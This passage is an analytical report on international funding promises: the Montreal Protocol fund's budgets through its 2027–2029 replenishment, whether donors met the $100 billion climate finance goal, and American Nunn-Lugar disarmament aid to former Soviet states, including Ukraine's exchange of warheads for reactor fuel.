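| 2009–2011 | 400.0 | 73.9 | 16.1 | 490.0 |
| 2012–2014 | 400.0 | 34.9 | 15.1 | 450.0 |
| 2015–2017 | 437.5 | 64.0 | 6.0 | 507.5 |
| 2018–2020 | 500.0 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 540.0 |
| 2021–2023 | 475.0 | 65.0 | – | 540.0 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 428.7 | 10.7 | 965.0 |
| 2027–2029 | 360.0 | 335.0 | – | 695.0 |

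The fund's budgets from 1991 to 2026 total $6.30 billion, of which $5.21 billion is new contributions. Most of the rest is money carried over from earlier budget periods.

For three decades donors promised between $400 million and $526 million in each full round. These amounts were steady in dollars but declined slowly after inflation. The stability helped recipients, whose agreements often outlast a single budget.

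By the fund's own count, donors pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025. The committee approved $4.49 billion (87% of pledges), and the fund disbursed $3.90 billion (76%) for recipients' projects. About 9% of the money for individual countries went to those that use only small amounts of the chemicals the protocol controls.

### Late money and lost money

The $650 million between pledges and approvals includes both unpaid contributions and money that had arrived but that the committee had not yet committed, so these totals do not show how much donors have failed to pay. They still set a rough limit on the unpaid amount. The committee approves projects against cash and notes in hand, so contributions and interest together must have totaled at least $4.49 billion.

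In late 1996, donors owed the fund $151.1 million, or 22% of everything due since 1991, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*. The fund expected to collect $66.7 million of the $86.4 million owed for 1996, but only $1.4 million of the $64.7 million owed from earlier years. If these expectations proved right, donors would eventually have paid about 88% of the contributions due from 1991 to 1996.

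The shortfall from late payments was holding back projects. After its meeting that autumn, the committee had only $6.7 million left to allocate.

Russia and other former Soviet states owed much of the old debt. The treaty classed them as developed countries, so they owed contributions while their economies were collapsing. The Global Environment Facility, a separate fund, paid for much of their own conversion away from CFCs, so several were receiving aid for the same purpose they owed money for. Some neighbours, including Armenia and Georgia, later qualified as Article 5 parties and received money from the Multilateral Fund.

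Seven former Soviet states outside the European Union are still on the list of donors. In 2024–2026 they owed a combined $6.4 million a year, including $5.5 million from Russia, which was 3.7% of all contributions due. If none of them paid for a year, the fund would lose far less than if Japan missed its annual contribution of $23.8 million. The treasurer records disputed contributions, which donors deny owing, separately from ordinary arrears, so a low arrears figure can leave out money the fund believes it is owed.

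### Why so much money was left over

Until 2023, money carried over from earlier periods never made up more than about 15% of a budget. It made up 44% of the 2024–2026 budget, which explains how the parties reached a record total. That budget was 79% larger than the one before, but new contributions rose by only 11%.

Much of the extra money dated from 2018–2020. Of the money due in those years, $246 million remained unused, equal to 46% of that period's budget, and the parties had agreed to hold it until after 2023. The pandemic then disrupted projects and negotiations. IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022) reported that governments did not settle the 2021–2023 budget until July 2022, halfway through that period.

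When the parties adopted the $965 million budget, they told the Executive Committee to commit all of it, as far as possible, by the end of 2026. The committee evidently fell well short, since the next budget began with $335 million carried over. If all of that came from the $965 million, the committee used about $630 million in three years. That would still be more than the total budget of any earlier period, so the fund's spending seems to have grown, but by less than its budget.

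HFC plans are one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the committee had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). That averages $1.9 million per country. Other countries had not submitted plans or had not ratified the amendment.

### The 2026 decision in Kigali

The parties met in Kigali in November 2026 and agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new contributions. Donors' total yearly payments would fall from $175.2 million to an average of $120 million. If Germany's share stayed the same, its yearly payment would drop from $18.1 million to about $12.4 million.

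This budget is the second largest in the fund's history, but its new contributions are the smallest since the fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation. Old and new money can both pay for projects, so the total is the better figure to compare with need. It covers between 41% and 57% of the panel's revised estimate. New contributions, which are a better guide to donors' effort, fell by 32%.

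Donors had set out their reasons at the preparatory meeting in Bangkok in July. Australia and the United States said that the previous round had provided far more than recipients needed. New Zealand complained that overestimates lead to large rollovers. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted the panel to use actual consumption and to check how much of their past funding recipients had used. The United States also said the panel had focused on "maximalist" scenarios.

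The argument about actual consumption arises from how the treaty measures HFC cuts. Each country has a baseline, which for most developing countries is average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus 65% of the country's HCFC baseline. The HCFC portion leaves room for growth. For example, a country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes might use only 700. The 10% cut due in 2029 would allow it 900 tonnes, so it would already comply. The panel, following its instructions, would still estimate the cost of cutting from 1,000 to 900. Donors object to paying for a cut of 100 tonnes that nobody is using.

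Recipients can reply that the country won't stay at 700 tonnes. Demand for cooling is growing quickly in hot countries, and a government that waits until it reaches its limit will have more equipment to replace. In Bangkok, several parties opposed any calculation based on the latest consumption. China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye cited their rising technical and financial needs and wanted the budget to match the panel's estimate. Cuba noted that a small country needs customs training, licences and technicians however little it consumes. A price per kilogram can badly underestimate these costs.

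The early results partly support the donors. Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023. The panel found that HFC production in China and India was well below the coming limits, and saw no need for investment money there before 2030. Even the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had recommended a budget close to the previous $965 million, well below the panel's lowest figure, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). But the first targets are also the easiest, and much of the unspent money was left over because plans arrived late, which is weak evidence that the work was unnecessary.

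The Ozone Secretariat described the result as "adequate support" that also deals with the unspent balance. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates disagreed, saying the sum did not reflect real and growing needs. Whether it is adequate depends largely on how quickly recipients submit their plans. The new budget is about 10% larger than the fund's apparent spending in 2024–2026, so it can sustain that pace. If countries instead move as fast as the panel assumed, the committee will have to delay approvals until after 2029. The panel already expects 2030–2032 to require another $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion.

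## Was the $100 billion climate finance promise kept?

In 2009, at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen, developed countries set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. Governments later extended the goal to 2025. The annual goal was about nineteen times the $5.2 billion in new contributions that donors promised the Montreal Protocol's fund for the whole period from 1991 to 2026. By the most widely cited count, developed countries fell short of the goal in 2020 and 2021 and exceeded it each year from 2022 to 2024. The figure for 2025 is due in 2027.

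That count comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The charity Oxfam, which values loans differently and leaves out private investment, puts the 2024 total at less than half of the goal.

### What the 2009 text left open

According to the OECD, donors made the offer in the context of "meaningful mitigation actions" (real efforts to limit emissions) and openness about carrying them out. The offer was therefore an inducement as well as aid. Colenbrander, a researcher at the think tank ODI, quotes the original promise of "new and additional, predictable and adequate" funding from public and private sources. Governments formalized the goal at Cancún in 2010. In Paris in 2015, they extended it to 2025 but kept it at $100 billion a year, without adjusting for inflation.

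ODI's *A fair share of climate finance?* (2021) explains that the climate agreements rely on pledges and contain no formula for dividing the total among donors.

Governments also did not settle what counts. A country can "mobilise" money by giving it, lending it or persuading a private investor to put it in. Accountants can count all of a loan or only the part that amounts to a gift. In *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a study for Oxfam, Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition for any of this and argue that the lack of one has let donors overstate their support by a wide margin.

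### What the OECD counts

The OECD adds up four kinds of finance. One is bilateral finance, which is what a donor's own aid agency or development bank gives, lends or invests. Donors label climate action as each project's main aim, a secondary aim or not an aim. When it is a secondary aim, governments count between 30% and 100% of the project's cost. A $10 million irrigation project with climate action as a secondary aim can therefore add $3 million to the total if New Zealand pays for it, and $10 million if the donor counts the full cost.

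The OECD credits developed countries with a share of the money that development banks and climate funds put into projects. The share reflects those countries' contributions to the institution and, for banks, its ability to borrow on financial markets. It is 61.2% for the African Development Bank, so a $100 million loan from that bank counts as $61.2 million towards the goal. According to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024*, development banks provided $71.3 billion of climate finance in 2024, of which $50.5 billion counted. The banks borrowed much of that money against their members' capital, so it never passed through a donor's budget.

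Export credits are official loans, guarantees and insurance that help a country's companies sell goods abroad, in this case mostly renewable energy equipment. Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups, objects in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* that such credits mainly benefit companies in the donor country. They make up only about 3% of the total.

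Mobilised private finance is the most complicated item. For example, the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, might arrange a $100 million loan for a solar farm, lending $30 million itself and raising $70 million from private banks. If no other public body takes part, it can claim all $70 million as mobilised. Developed countries' share of the corporation is 65.4%, so the deal adds $65.4 million to the climate finance total, including $45.8 million of private money. When several public lenders take part, each may claim only part of the private money, so that none of it is counted twice. The OECD leaves out private investment that follows from a change in policy, such as a new subsidy for wind power.

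Much of the series records commitments, so it can include a project years before the money is spent. The table combines the OECD's figures up to 2022 with those for 2023 and 2024 in Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026).

| Year ($ billion) | Bilateral | Multilateral | Export credits | Mobilised private | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 52.4 |
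| 2014 | 23.1 | 20.4 | 1.6 | 16.7 | 61.8 |
| 2015 | 25.9 | 16.2 | 2.5 | – | – |
| 2016 | 28.0 | 18.9 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 58.5 |
| 2017 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 71.6 |
| 2018 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 79.9 |
| 2019 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 80.4 |
| 2020 | 31.4 | 36.9 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 83.3 |
| 2021 | 34.5 | 38.7 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 89.6 |
| 2022 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 115.9 |
| 2023 | 50.2 | 54.1 | 5.6 | 22.9 | 132.8 |
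| 2024 | 43.9 | 57.7 | 4.6 | 30.5 | 136.7 |

The OECD has no figure for private climate finance in 2015 because it was changing its method, so the totals for 2013 and 2014 are not directly comparable with later ones.

### The amount and the date

Donors met the $100 billion goal in 2022, two years late. They were $16.7 billion short in 2020 and $10.4 billion short in 2021. The total rose by $26.3 billion in 2022, the largest increase in the series, and development banks supplied almost half of it. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024) notes that donors reached the goal a year earlier than the OECD had projected before the Glasgow climate conference of 2021.

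Climate finance from 2020 to 2024 totalled $558 billion, or about $112 billion a year, so later surpluses more than made up for the early shortfall. But the goal was annual, and a government that needed money for a flood defence in 2020 could not use the surplus from 2024.

Donors have met the promised amount since 2022, if private investment and the full value of loans are counted. Without private investment and export credits, the total first passed $100 billion in 2023, at $104.3 billion, and fell to $101.6 billion in 2024. Inflation also made the goal easier to reach. US consumer prices rose by about 46% between 2009 and 2024, so the record 2024 total, including private investment and export credits, was worth about $93 billion in 2009 dollars.

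The recent figures are somewhat uncertain. The OECD had to estimate one provider's bilateral finance for 2023 and 2024 from aid data the provider had reported elsewhere. Official data are also published late. The totals for 2023 appeared in May 2026, more than two years after the year ended, and the OECD expects no data for 2025 before 2027.

The donors may well have met the goal in 2025 too, despite large aid cuts. Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025) estimated that planned cuts could reduce public climate finance to between $73 billion and $79 billion that year. If private finance and export credits stayed at their 2024 levels, the total would still be $108 billion to $114 billion.

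### One loan, two values

Suppose a donor lends $100 million to a lower-middle-income country for a solar plant. The borrower repays $5 million of the principal each year for 20 years and pays 2% annual interest on the remaining balance, so it returns $121 million in all. Counted at face value, the loan adds $100 million towards the goal, and the repayments are never subtracted.

The alternative is to count only the loan's grant equivalent, which is the part the donor is in effect giving away:

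grant equivalent = face value − present value of the repayments

The present value is what the future repayments are worth today, and it depends on the discount rate. Kowalzig and colleagues base the rate on the donor's own borrowing cost, plus a margin for the risk that the borrower defaults. If the donor borrows at 4% and the margin is 1%, the discount rate is 5%. The repayments are then worth $77.4 million today, and the grant equivalent is $22.6 million.

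The OECD uses grant equivalents in its general aid statistics, but not for the $100 billion goal. For loans to lower-middle-income countries, it uses a fixed discount rate of 7%, which makes a loan look more generous than a lower rate would.

| Interest on the loan | Face value | Grant equivalent at 5% | Grant equivalent at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 million | $22.6 million | $33.6 million |
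| 5% | $100 million | $0 | $13.4 million |
| 6% | $100 million | −$7.5 million | $6.7 million |

If a donor promised $100 million and made only the 2% loan, its delivery ratio would be 100% at face value and 23% by grant equivalent at the 5% discount rate. A loan at 6% interest would also count in full at face value, even though the donor could expect to profit from it. Counting loans at face value also gives donors a reason to lend instead of giving grants, because a $25 million grant would cost the donor more than the 2% loan but add only a quarter as much to the total.

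The OECD mainly defends its method as consistent with the reporting rules that governments adopted under the Paris Agreement. Under those rules, governments usually report loans at face value and may add the grant equivalent. The wording of the goal also supports the OECD's case, since donors promised to mobilise money, and a $100 million loan puts $100 million into a solar plant. However, the OECD began this work in 2015 at the donors' request, and developed countries resisted making grant equivalents compulsory, according to Kowalzig and colleagues.

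Neither figure measures what the loan is worth to the borrower. A country that would otherwise borrow at 10% gains about $46 million from the 2% loan, twice what it costs the donor. Rich governments can borrow at low rates and pass those rates on, so lending can be a sensible way to help a country that can afford the debt.

### Oxfam's recalculation

Kowalzig and colleagues apply grant equivalents to all climate finance. They start from the OECD's database of climate-related projects and keep only the developed countries' share. For bilateral projects, they then count only the portion that concerns climate, which they put at 30% to 50% for most projects with climate as a secondary aim and 85% to 100% where it is the main aim. They count grants in full, loans at their grant equivalent, and export credits, guarantees, equity and mobilised private finance as zero.

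| 2024 ($ billion) | OECD total | Oxfam estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral finance | 43.9 | 18.9–28.0 |
| Development banks | 50.5 | 9.9–11.3 |
| Climate funds and other multilateral bodies | 7.2 | 4.0–5.4 |
| Export credits | 4.6 | 0 |
| Mobilised private finance | 30.5 | 0 |
| Total | 136.7 | 32.7–44.7 |

The result is between 24% and 33% of the OECD's total. Development banks account for the largest part of the difference because many of their loans carry interest close to the market rate. The World Bank's ordinary loans in 2024 had an average grant element of −4.6%, so the study's model treats them as slightly profitable. Loans from its arm for the poorest countries had a grant element of at least 56%.

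The study leaves out about $35 billion in private finance and export credits. This is harsh, because the promise expressly included private sources. But adding the private money back to the high estimate gives only $75 billion, so donors would still have missed the goal. Using the OECD's discount rates raises the study's range only to $36.6–49.3 billion. Whether donors delivered the promised amount therefore depends mainly on whether loans count in full.

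Some of Oxfam's other choices are open to dispute. Oxfam counts guarantees and equity as zero even though they put public money at risk, and its low estimate applies the strictest donors' percentages to everyone. But the study also accepts the development banks' own figures for how much of each project concerns climate, which may be too high. Kowalzig and colleagues accept that donors followed the agreed method and do not call the official figures wrong. They offer their own estimate as a measure of financial effort.

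For 2022, Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report*, published with the charity CARE, put the true value at $28–35 billion. The increase since then does not necessarily mean donors have become more generous, because Oxfam has changed its method for development banks and higher interest rates have made it more expensive for donors to lend on the same terms.

### Who received the money

The goal set no share for any group of countries. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7% of the total, although they have roughly a tenth of the developing world's people. Lower-middle-income countries received 39%, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. By region, Asia received 36% and Africa 31%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026).

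According to the OECD, total climate finance rose by $20.8 billion between 2022 and 2024, but the amount for low-income countries fell by $1.5 billion from its 2022 peak.

Private investors are one reason, because they prefer projects that earn an income, such as solar farms, in countries where they expect repayment. Only 3% of mobilised private finance went to low-income countries between 2016 and 2024, so these countries will tend to gain little when the total grows through private investment. They do receive better terms on public finance, about 65% of which came to them as grants over the same period.

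The least developed countries, a UN category that includes some lower-middle-income countries such as Bangladesh, received an average of $24.5 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. Eurodad says more than half of this was loans. Small island states received $3.8 billion in each year. The OECD's list of developing countries in the 2026 report includes the Bahamas, Barbados and Seychelles, along with much richer states such as Singapore and Qatar, although Eurodad complains that the OECD's list excludes several small islands.

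Loans made up 67% of public climate finance in 2024, and grants 29%. Three quarters of bilateral loans had better-than-market terms, compared with about a quarter of loans from multilateral institutions. As multilateral institutions provide a larger share of the finance, average terms may therefore get worse even while the total rises. Climate Action Network's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026), a collection of campaigners' reactions, notes that the share of bilateral loans on better-than-market terms has also declined.

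Mitigation, or cutting emissions, received 64% of the money in 2024. Adaptation, which means preparing for floods, droughts and other effects of climate change, received 25%, or $34.7 billion. In the Paris Agreement, governments said they would aim for a balance between the two. At Glasgow in 2021, they called on developed countries to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025, which would have required another $5.8 billion that year. Adaptation depends far more than mitigation on public money, particularly grants, because projects such as sea walls earn no revenue.

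As far as the OECD's own figures can show, the donors' record is weakest on how much of the money came as grants and how much went to the poorest countries. This did not breach the $100 billion goal, because donors had not promised a minimum amount of grants or a share for the poorest countries.

### New money or relabelled aid?

In 2009, donors promised "new and additional" money without setting a baseline for measuring it. A donor could compare its climate finance with what it spent in 2009, its existing aid plans, or the old UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and whether the money counts as new and additional depends on which comparison it uses.

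*A fair share of climate finance?* (Pettinotti, Colenbrander and colleagues, 2025) applies a strict test under which donors owe climate finance on top of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Only five developed countries gave that much aid in 2023, so most donors fail the test regardless of their climate spending.

A weaker test is whether aid has grown along with climate finance. Total aid from rich countries rose by more than half between 2013 and 2024, while bilateral climate finance nearly doubled. Some of the climate money may therefore have been new and some diverted from health or schools, but nobody can observe what donors would have spent without the goal. Concern about diversion has grown as aid budgets shrink. The campaign group 350.org warns in *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024* (2026) that donors increasingly relabel a falling aid budget as climate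 finance.

Export credits and private investment do not come out of aid budgets, so relabelling is less of a concern for them, though some of those deals might have gone ahead anyway. Overall, donors have not shown that the money was additional, and the goal never required them to.

### Which countries paid their share?

Researchers at ODI have tried to supply the missing formula. They give equal weight to a country's share of the donors' national income, carbon dioxide emissions since 1990 and population:

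fair share = $100 billion × (income share + emissions share + population share) ÷ 3

In its first study, in 2021, ODI found that only Germany, Norway and Sweden were paying their fair share. According to Pettinotti and colleagues, 15 of the 23 countries were doing so by 2023. The researchers' figures cover only public finance and include each country's share of what development banks and climate funds provide.

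| Country, 2023 | Fair share ($ billion) | Provided ($ billion) | Surplus or shortfall ($ billion) | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.61 | 2.31 | +1.70 | 376% |
| France | 5.30 | 11.99 | +6.69 | 226% |
| Japan | 10.60 | 22.26 | +11.66 | 210% |
| Germany | 8.22 | 14.37 | +6.15 | 175% |
| United Kingdom | 5.85 | 6.06 | +0.21 | 104% |
| Canada | 4.29 | 3.39 | −0.90 | 79% |
| Italy | 4.66 | 3.40 | −1.26 | 73% |
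| Australia | 3.01 | 1.69 | −1.32 | 56% |
| United States | 44.73 | 18.41 | −26.32 | 41% |
| Greece | 0.77 | 0.17 | −0.60 | 22% |

The 23 countries together provided $98.2 billion, nearly the $100 billion goal, but only because some paid far more than their fair share. The United States fell $26.3 billion short of its share. The other 22 countries nearly made up the difference by providing $79.8 billion, compared with their combined fair share of $55.3 billion.

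No government has accepted these shares, and different weights would change them. But the conclusion about the United States does not depend much on the weights. It has about 35% of the 23 countries' population, so even under a formula based on population alone, the measure most favourable to it, its share would have been about $35 billion, nearly twice what it provided.

The ranking of the leading donors is less certain, because the calculation counts loans at face value. France and Japan lend much of their climate money and can expect to recover most of it. Kowalzig and colleagues estimate that each $1 lent on favourable terms in 2023 cost France about 26 cents and Japan about 39 cents. Norway and Sweden rely much more on grants, so their lead over countries that paid less than their share would probably remain if loans were counted differently.

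## What did American disarmament aid deliver to the former Soviet states?

The United States provided most of the aid for disarming the former Soviet Union, so donors had little reason to argue about how much each should pay. In November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow, the US Congress let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help the Soviet Union and its successors destroy, transport and guard their weapons. The programme's official name is Cooperative Threat Reduction, but many people call it Nunn-Lugar after Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the senators who proposed it.

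The Soviet Union broke up a month later, leaving about 30,000 nuclear weapons and at least 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. American equipment for dismantling missiles and bombers was slow to reach these states. Ukraine depended on it, but Russia had destroyed hundreds of launchers before its deliveries began.

### An American law with yearly budgets

No treaty obliged the United States to pay for disarmament in the former Soviet states. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, provided no money for removing them. The aid was instead authorized by a US statute, the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act. According to the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, the Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8 because even firm opponents of foreign aid saw its value. Congress then set the funding each year, which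 the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* puts at $300 million to $400 million annually from 1992 to 1998.

Recipients had to sign an "umbrella agreement", which settled legal matters such as liability, and then narrower agreements for particular kinds of work. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the United States had 38 of these narrower agreements by mid-1995 and had the right to check how recipients used the aid.

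The Defense Department bought equipment and hired contractors instead of handing over cash. Equipment is harder to divert than money, but the recipient may not need it. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) reported that officials planned to send Russia cranes, bulldozers and cutting tools while acknowledging that the country already had similar equipment.

Congress also attached conditions to the aid. It barred Russia from receiving $60 million of the 1996 money because the president could not certify that Russia was meeting its obligations on biological weapons. The Defense Department made that money available to the other three countries.

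### Why the money moved slowly

US budget reports distinguish between the money Congress makes available, obligations (contracts and other binding commitments) and disbursements (payments). The 1996 figures come from GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996).

| Date | Available | Obligated | Disbursed | Share disbursed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1994 | just over $1 billion | $223 million | $50 million | 5% |
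| May 1995 | $1.25 billion | $599 million | $177 million | 14% |
| August 1996 | $1.5 billion | over $1 billion | $571 million | 38% |

The programme had lost some money before the first of these dates. For the first two years, Congress let the Defense Department transfer up to $400 million a year from its other accounts instead of providing new funds. Officials had two years to make each transfer, and they missed the deadline for $212 million of the first $400 million.

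Recipients caused delays too. Ukraine took nearly a year to sign an agreement on dismantling missiles, which held up $135 million. For almost two years, Russia's parliament delayed a centre for employing weapons scientists.

Some of the equipment was unsuitable or late. American officials tried to adapt surplus US railcars to carry warheads on Russian railways, but ran into difficulties and spent two years developing kits to improve Russian railcars instead. Armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit began to arrive shortly after Russia had finished removing short-range weapons from the other republics, although Russia later used some to bring warheads back from Ukraine.

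The programme moved faster than the disbursement figures suggest, because the Defense Department paid contractors long after they did the work. In March 1995, officials checked 18 projects at GAO's request and found that contractors had completed $205.7 million of work, almost twice the recorded payments.

In 1996 the Defense Department expected its programme to cost $3.2 billion through 2001. Other departments had begun their own projects, and total spending later passed $1 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. Total spending reached about $1.65 billion in 2013, but by then the Defense Department was doing roughly as much work outside the former Soviet Union as inside it. The sum of the yearly totals would therefore overstate what the former Soviet states received.

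### What the scorecard counts

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which managed the work for the Defense Department, kept a running count of results. Its *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the count at the end of May 2013, just before the agreement with Russia expired. The scorecard also covers Albania, where the programme destroyed a small stockpile of chemical weapons.

| Item | Stock around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Share of target | Share of stock |
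|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | 82% | 57% |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | 72% | 63% |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 | 76% | 60% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 | 100% | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 | 93% | 74% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 | 83% | 69% |
| Chemical agent (tonnes) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 5,477 | 75% | 10% |

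A "deactivated" warhead is one taken off its missile or bomber, and it may still exist. Russia dismantled its own warheads and did not want American help, so the scorecard cannot show how many it dismantled. The figures for missiles, silos and submarines are stronger evidence because START I let American inspectors check that Russia had eliminated them.

The programme had met three quarters of its chemical target but destroyed only a tenth of Russia's chemical stockpile, because the United States had agreed to help build a destruction plant at just one of the country's seven storage sites, Shchuch'ye. Most of the chemical destruction came late. An earlier scorecard, in *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, listed only 1,570 tonnes of chemical agent, but its count of 7,599 warheads was almost as high as the later one.

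The programme also improved security at 24 nuclear weapons storage sites and paid for 616 train shipments of warheads. This work may have prevented thefts, but there is no way to measure how many.

### Ukraine trades warheads for reactor fuel

Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed fairly quickly to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory, but Ukraine held out for better terms. It had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, along with 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers. Its government said it would give them up, but wanted compensation for the uranium in the warheads, help paying to dismantle the weapons, and protection against Russia. In November 1993 its parliament ratified START I with conditions that would have let Ukraine keep more than half of the warheads.

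The American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Under its terms, Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia would dilute weapons uranium into fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States would provide at least $175 million towards removing the missiles, silos and bombers. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), a history by a former US ambassador to Ukraine, describes how the three governments reached these terms.

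Ukraine and Russia were to exchange warheads for nuclear fuel in small steps. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads while Russia sent fuel rods containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. In February, officials from the two countries agreed on a schedule for each month. If either country stopped, the other could stop too, having lost little. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million against future uranium sales.

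The presidents put two of the commitments in private letters. Ukraine promised to send the last warhead by 1 June 1996, well before START I required, but did not want its public to know it would finish so early. Russia promised compensation for short-range nuclear weapons it had removed from Ukraine in 1992, but feared that other republics would demand the same.

| Benefit to Ukraine | Promise | What followed |
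|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel from Russia | 100 tons of low-enriched uranium in ten months, then more to match the remaining warheads | Fuel began to arrive by April 1994, about a month after the first warheads left |
| Debt relief from Russia | An amount to be agreed within four months | In February 1994 the two sides agreed on $400–520 million |
| Dismantling aid from the United States | At least $175 million | Contractors had done more than $52 million of work by March 1995; the last missile silo was gone in 2001 |
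| Security assurances | To take effect once Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | All three powers signed in December 1994; Russia violated them in 2014 and 2022 |

Ukraine sent the first 60 warheads to Russia in March 1994, before much American money had arrived. By June the Defense Department planned to spend $273 million in Ukraine but had recorded payments of only about $30,000. It had, however, supplied cranes, vehicles, batteries and fuel in response to an emergency request, and Ukrainian crews used them to move the warheads. Ukraine reported that it had returned about 700 warheads by April 1995, or 40% of the total, and it sent the last by the secret deadline.

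The American programme also planned to provide about 428 homes for demobilised officers in Ukraine. Ukrainian law entitled them to housing, which the government could not afford, and officials warned that a shortage could slow the dismantling of missiles.

### The assurances Russia violated

Ukraine also wanted a legal guarantee of its security and proposed a treaty in July 1993. American officials resisted strongly. According to Pifer, neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted to submit such a treaty to the Senate. They offered political "assurances" instead, drawn largely from commitments they had already made to other countries. Ukrainian and Russian each use a single word for both "assurance" and "guarantee", so the American delegation stated for the record that the texts meant the weaker term, "assurance". The other two delegations agreed.

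The United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion. They also agreed to consult if anyone questioned whether they were keeping these commitments, but none of them promised to defend Ukraine.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed uprising in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine called for consultations that year, but Russia did not take part. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain have given Ukraine weapons and money, though the Budapest Memorandum did not require them to.

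The exchange of warheads for fuel worked well, and Ukraine could enforce it by holding back the next trainload of warheads. It lost that leverage in June 1996, when it sent the last of them. The security assurances were supposed to last indefinitely, but Ukraine now had no means of enforcing them, and they were the part of the deal it would later need most.

The warheads might not have protected Ukraine either. Ukrainian troops guarded them, but American officials had heard that a missile launch required orders from both the Russian and Ukrainian presidents. Russia had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage. Ukraine might have overcome these obstacles, but it would have risked the isolation that North Korea and Iran have faced.

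### A sale worth more than the aid

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons material. Russia would dilute the uranium for use in power stations, and the United States Enrichment Corporation would sell it to electricity producers. American officials told Russia that it had to compensate Ukraine fairly for the uranium in warheads from Ukrainian territory.

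By the time Russia completed the deliveries in 2013, it had diluted uranium equivalent to about 20,000 warheads and earned roughly $17 billion, more than five times what the Defense Department had expected to spend on its whole programme through 2001. For much of the delivery period, the fuel made up about half of the uranium that American power stations used.

Electricity customers paid most of the bill, so the benefit depended less on yearly votes in Congress. Congress still had to provide $325 million to help settle a dispute over payment for natural uranium that interrupted the deal in the late 1990s. Few inducements can work this way, because the recipient must have something that buyers want and can safely use.

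### The Global Partnership's $20 billion

American allies had given much less. In 1994 they planned about $194 million of similar aid. At a summit in Canada in 2002, the G8 group of large economies launched the Global Partnership and pledged up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States. The money was initially for projects in Russia, and the priorities included destroying chemical weapons, dismantling old nuclear submarines and finding civilian work for weapons scientists.

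The pledge of "up to" $20 billion set a ceiling but no minimum. The American half came to $1 billion a year, about what the United States was already spending on such work, so it could largely keep its pledge by maintaining that spending. The other members' half was much larger relative to what they had given before. Donors ran and counted most of their own projects, so it is hard to compare the pledge with payments.

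European donors also needed legal protection in Russia and obtained it through a separate agreement in 2003. Nine countries and several European institutions used its protocol on liability and tax over the following decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015).

### Russia ends the arrangement

The United States wanted to continue its disarmament aid, but the recipient refused. In most disputes over treaty benefits, by contrast, recipients complain that donors have stopped paying, as North Korea did over promised energy aid.

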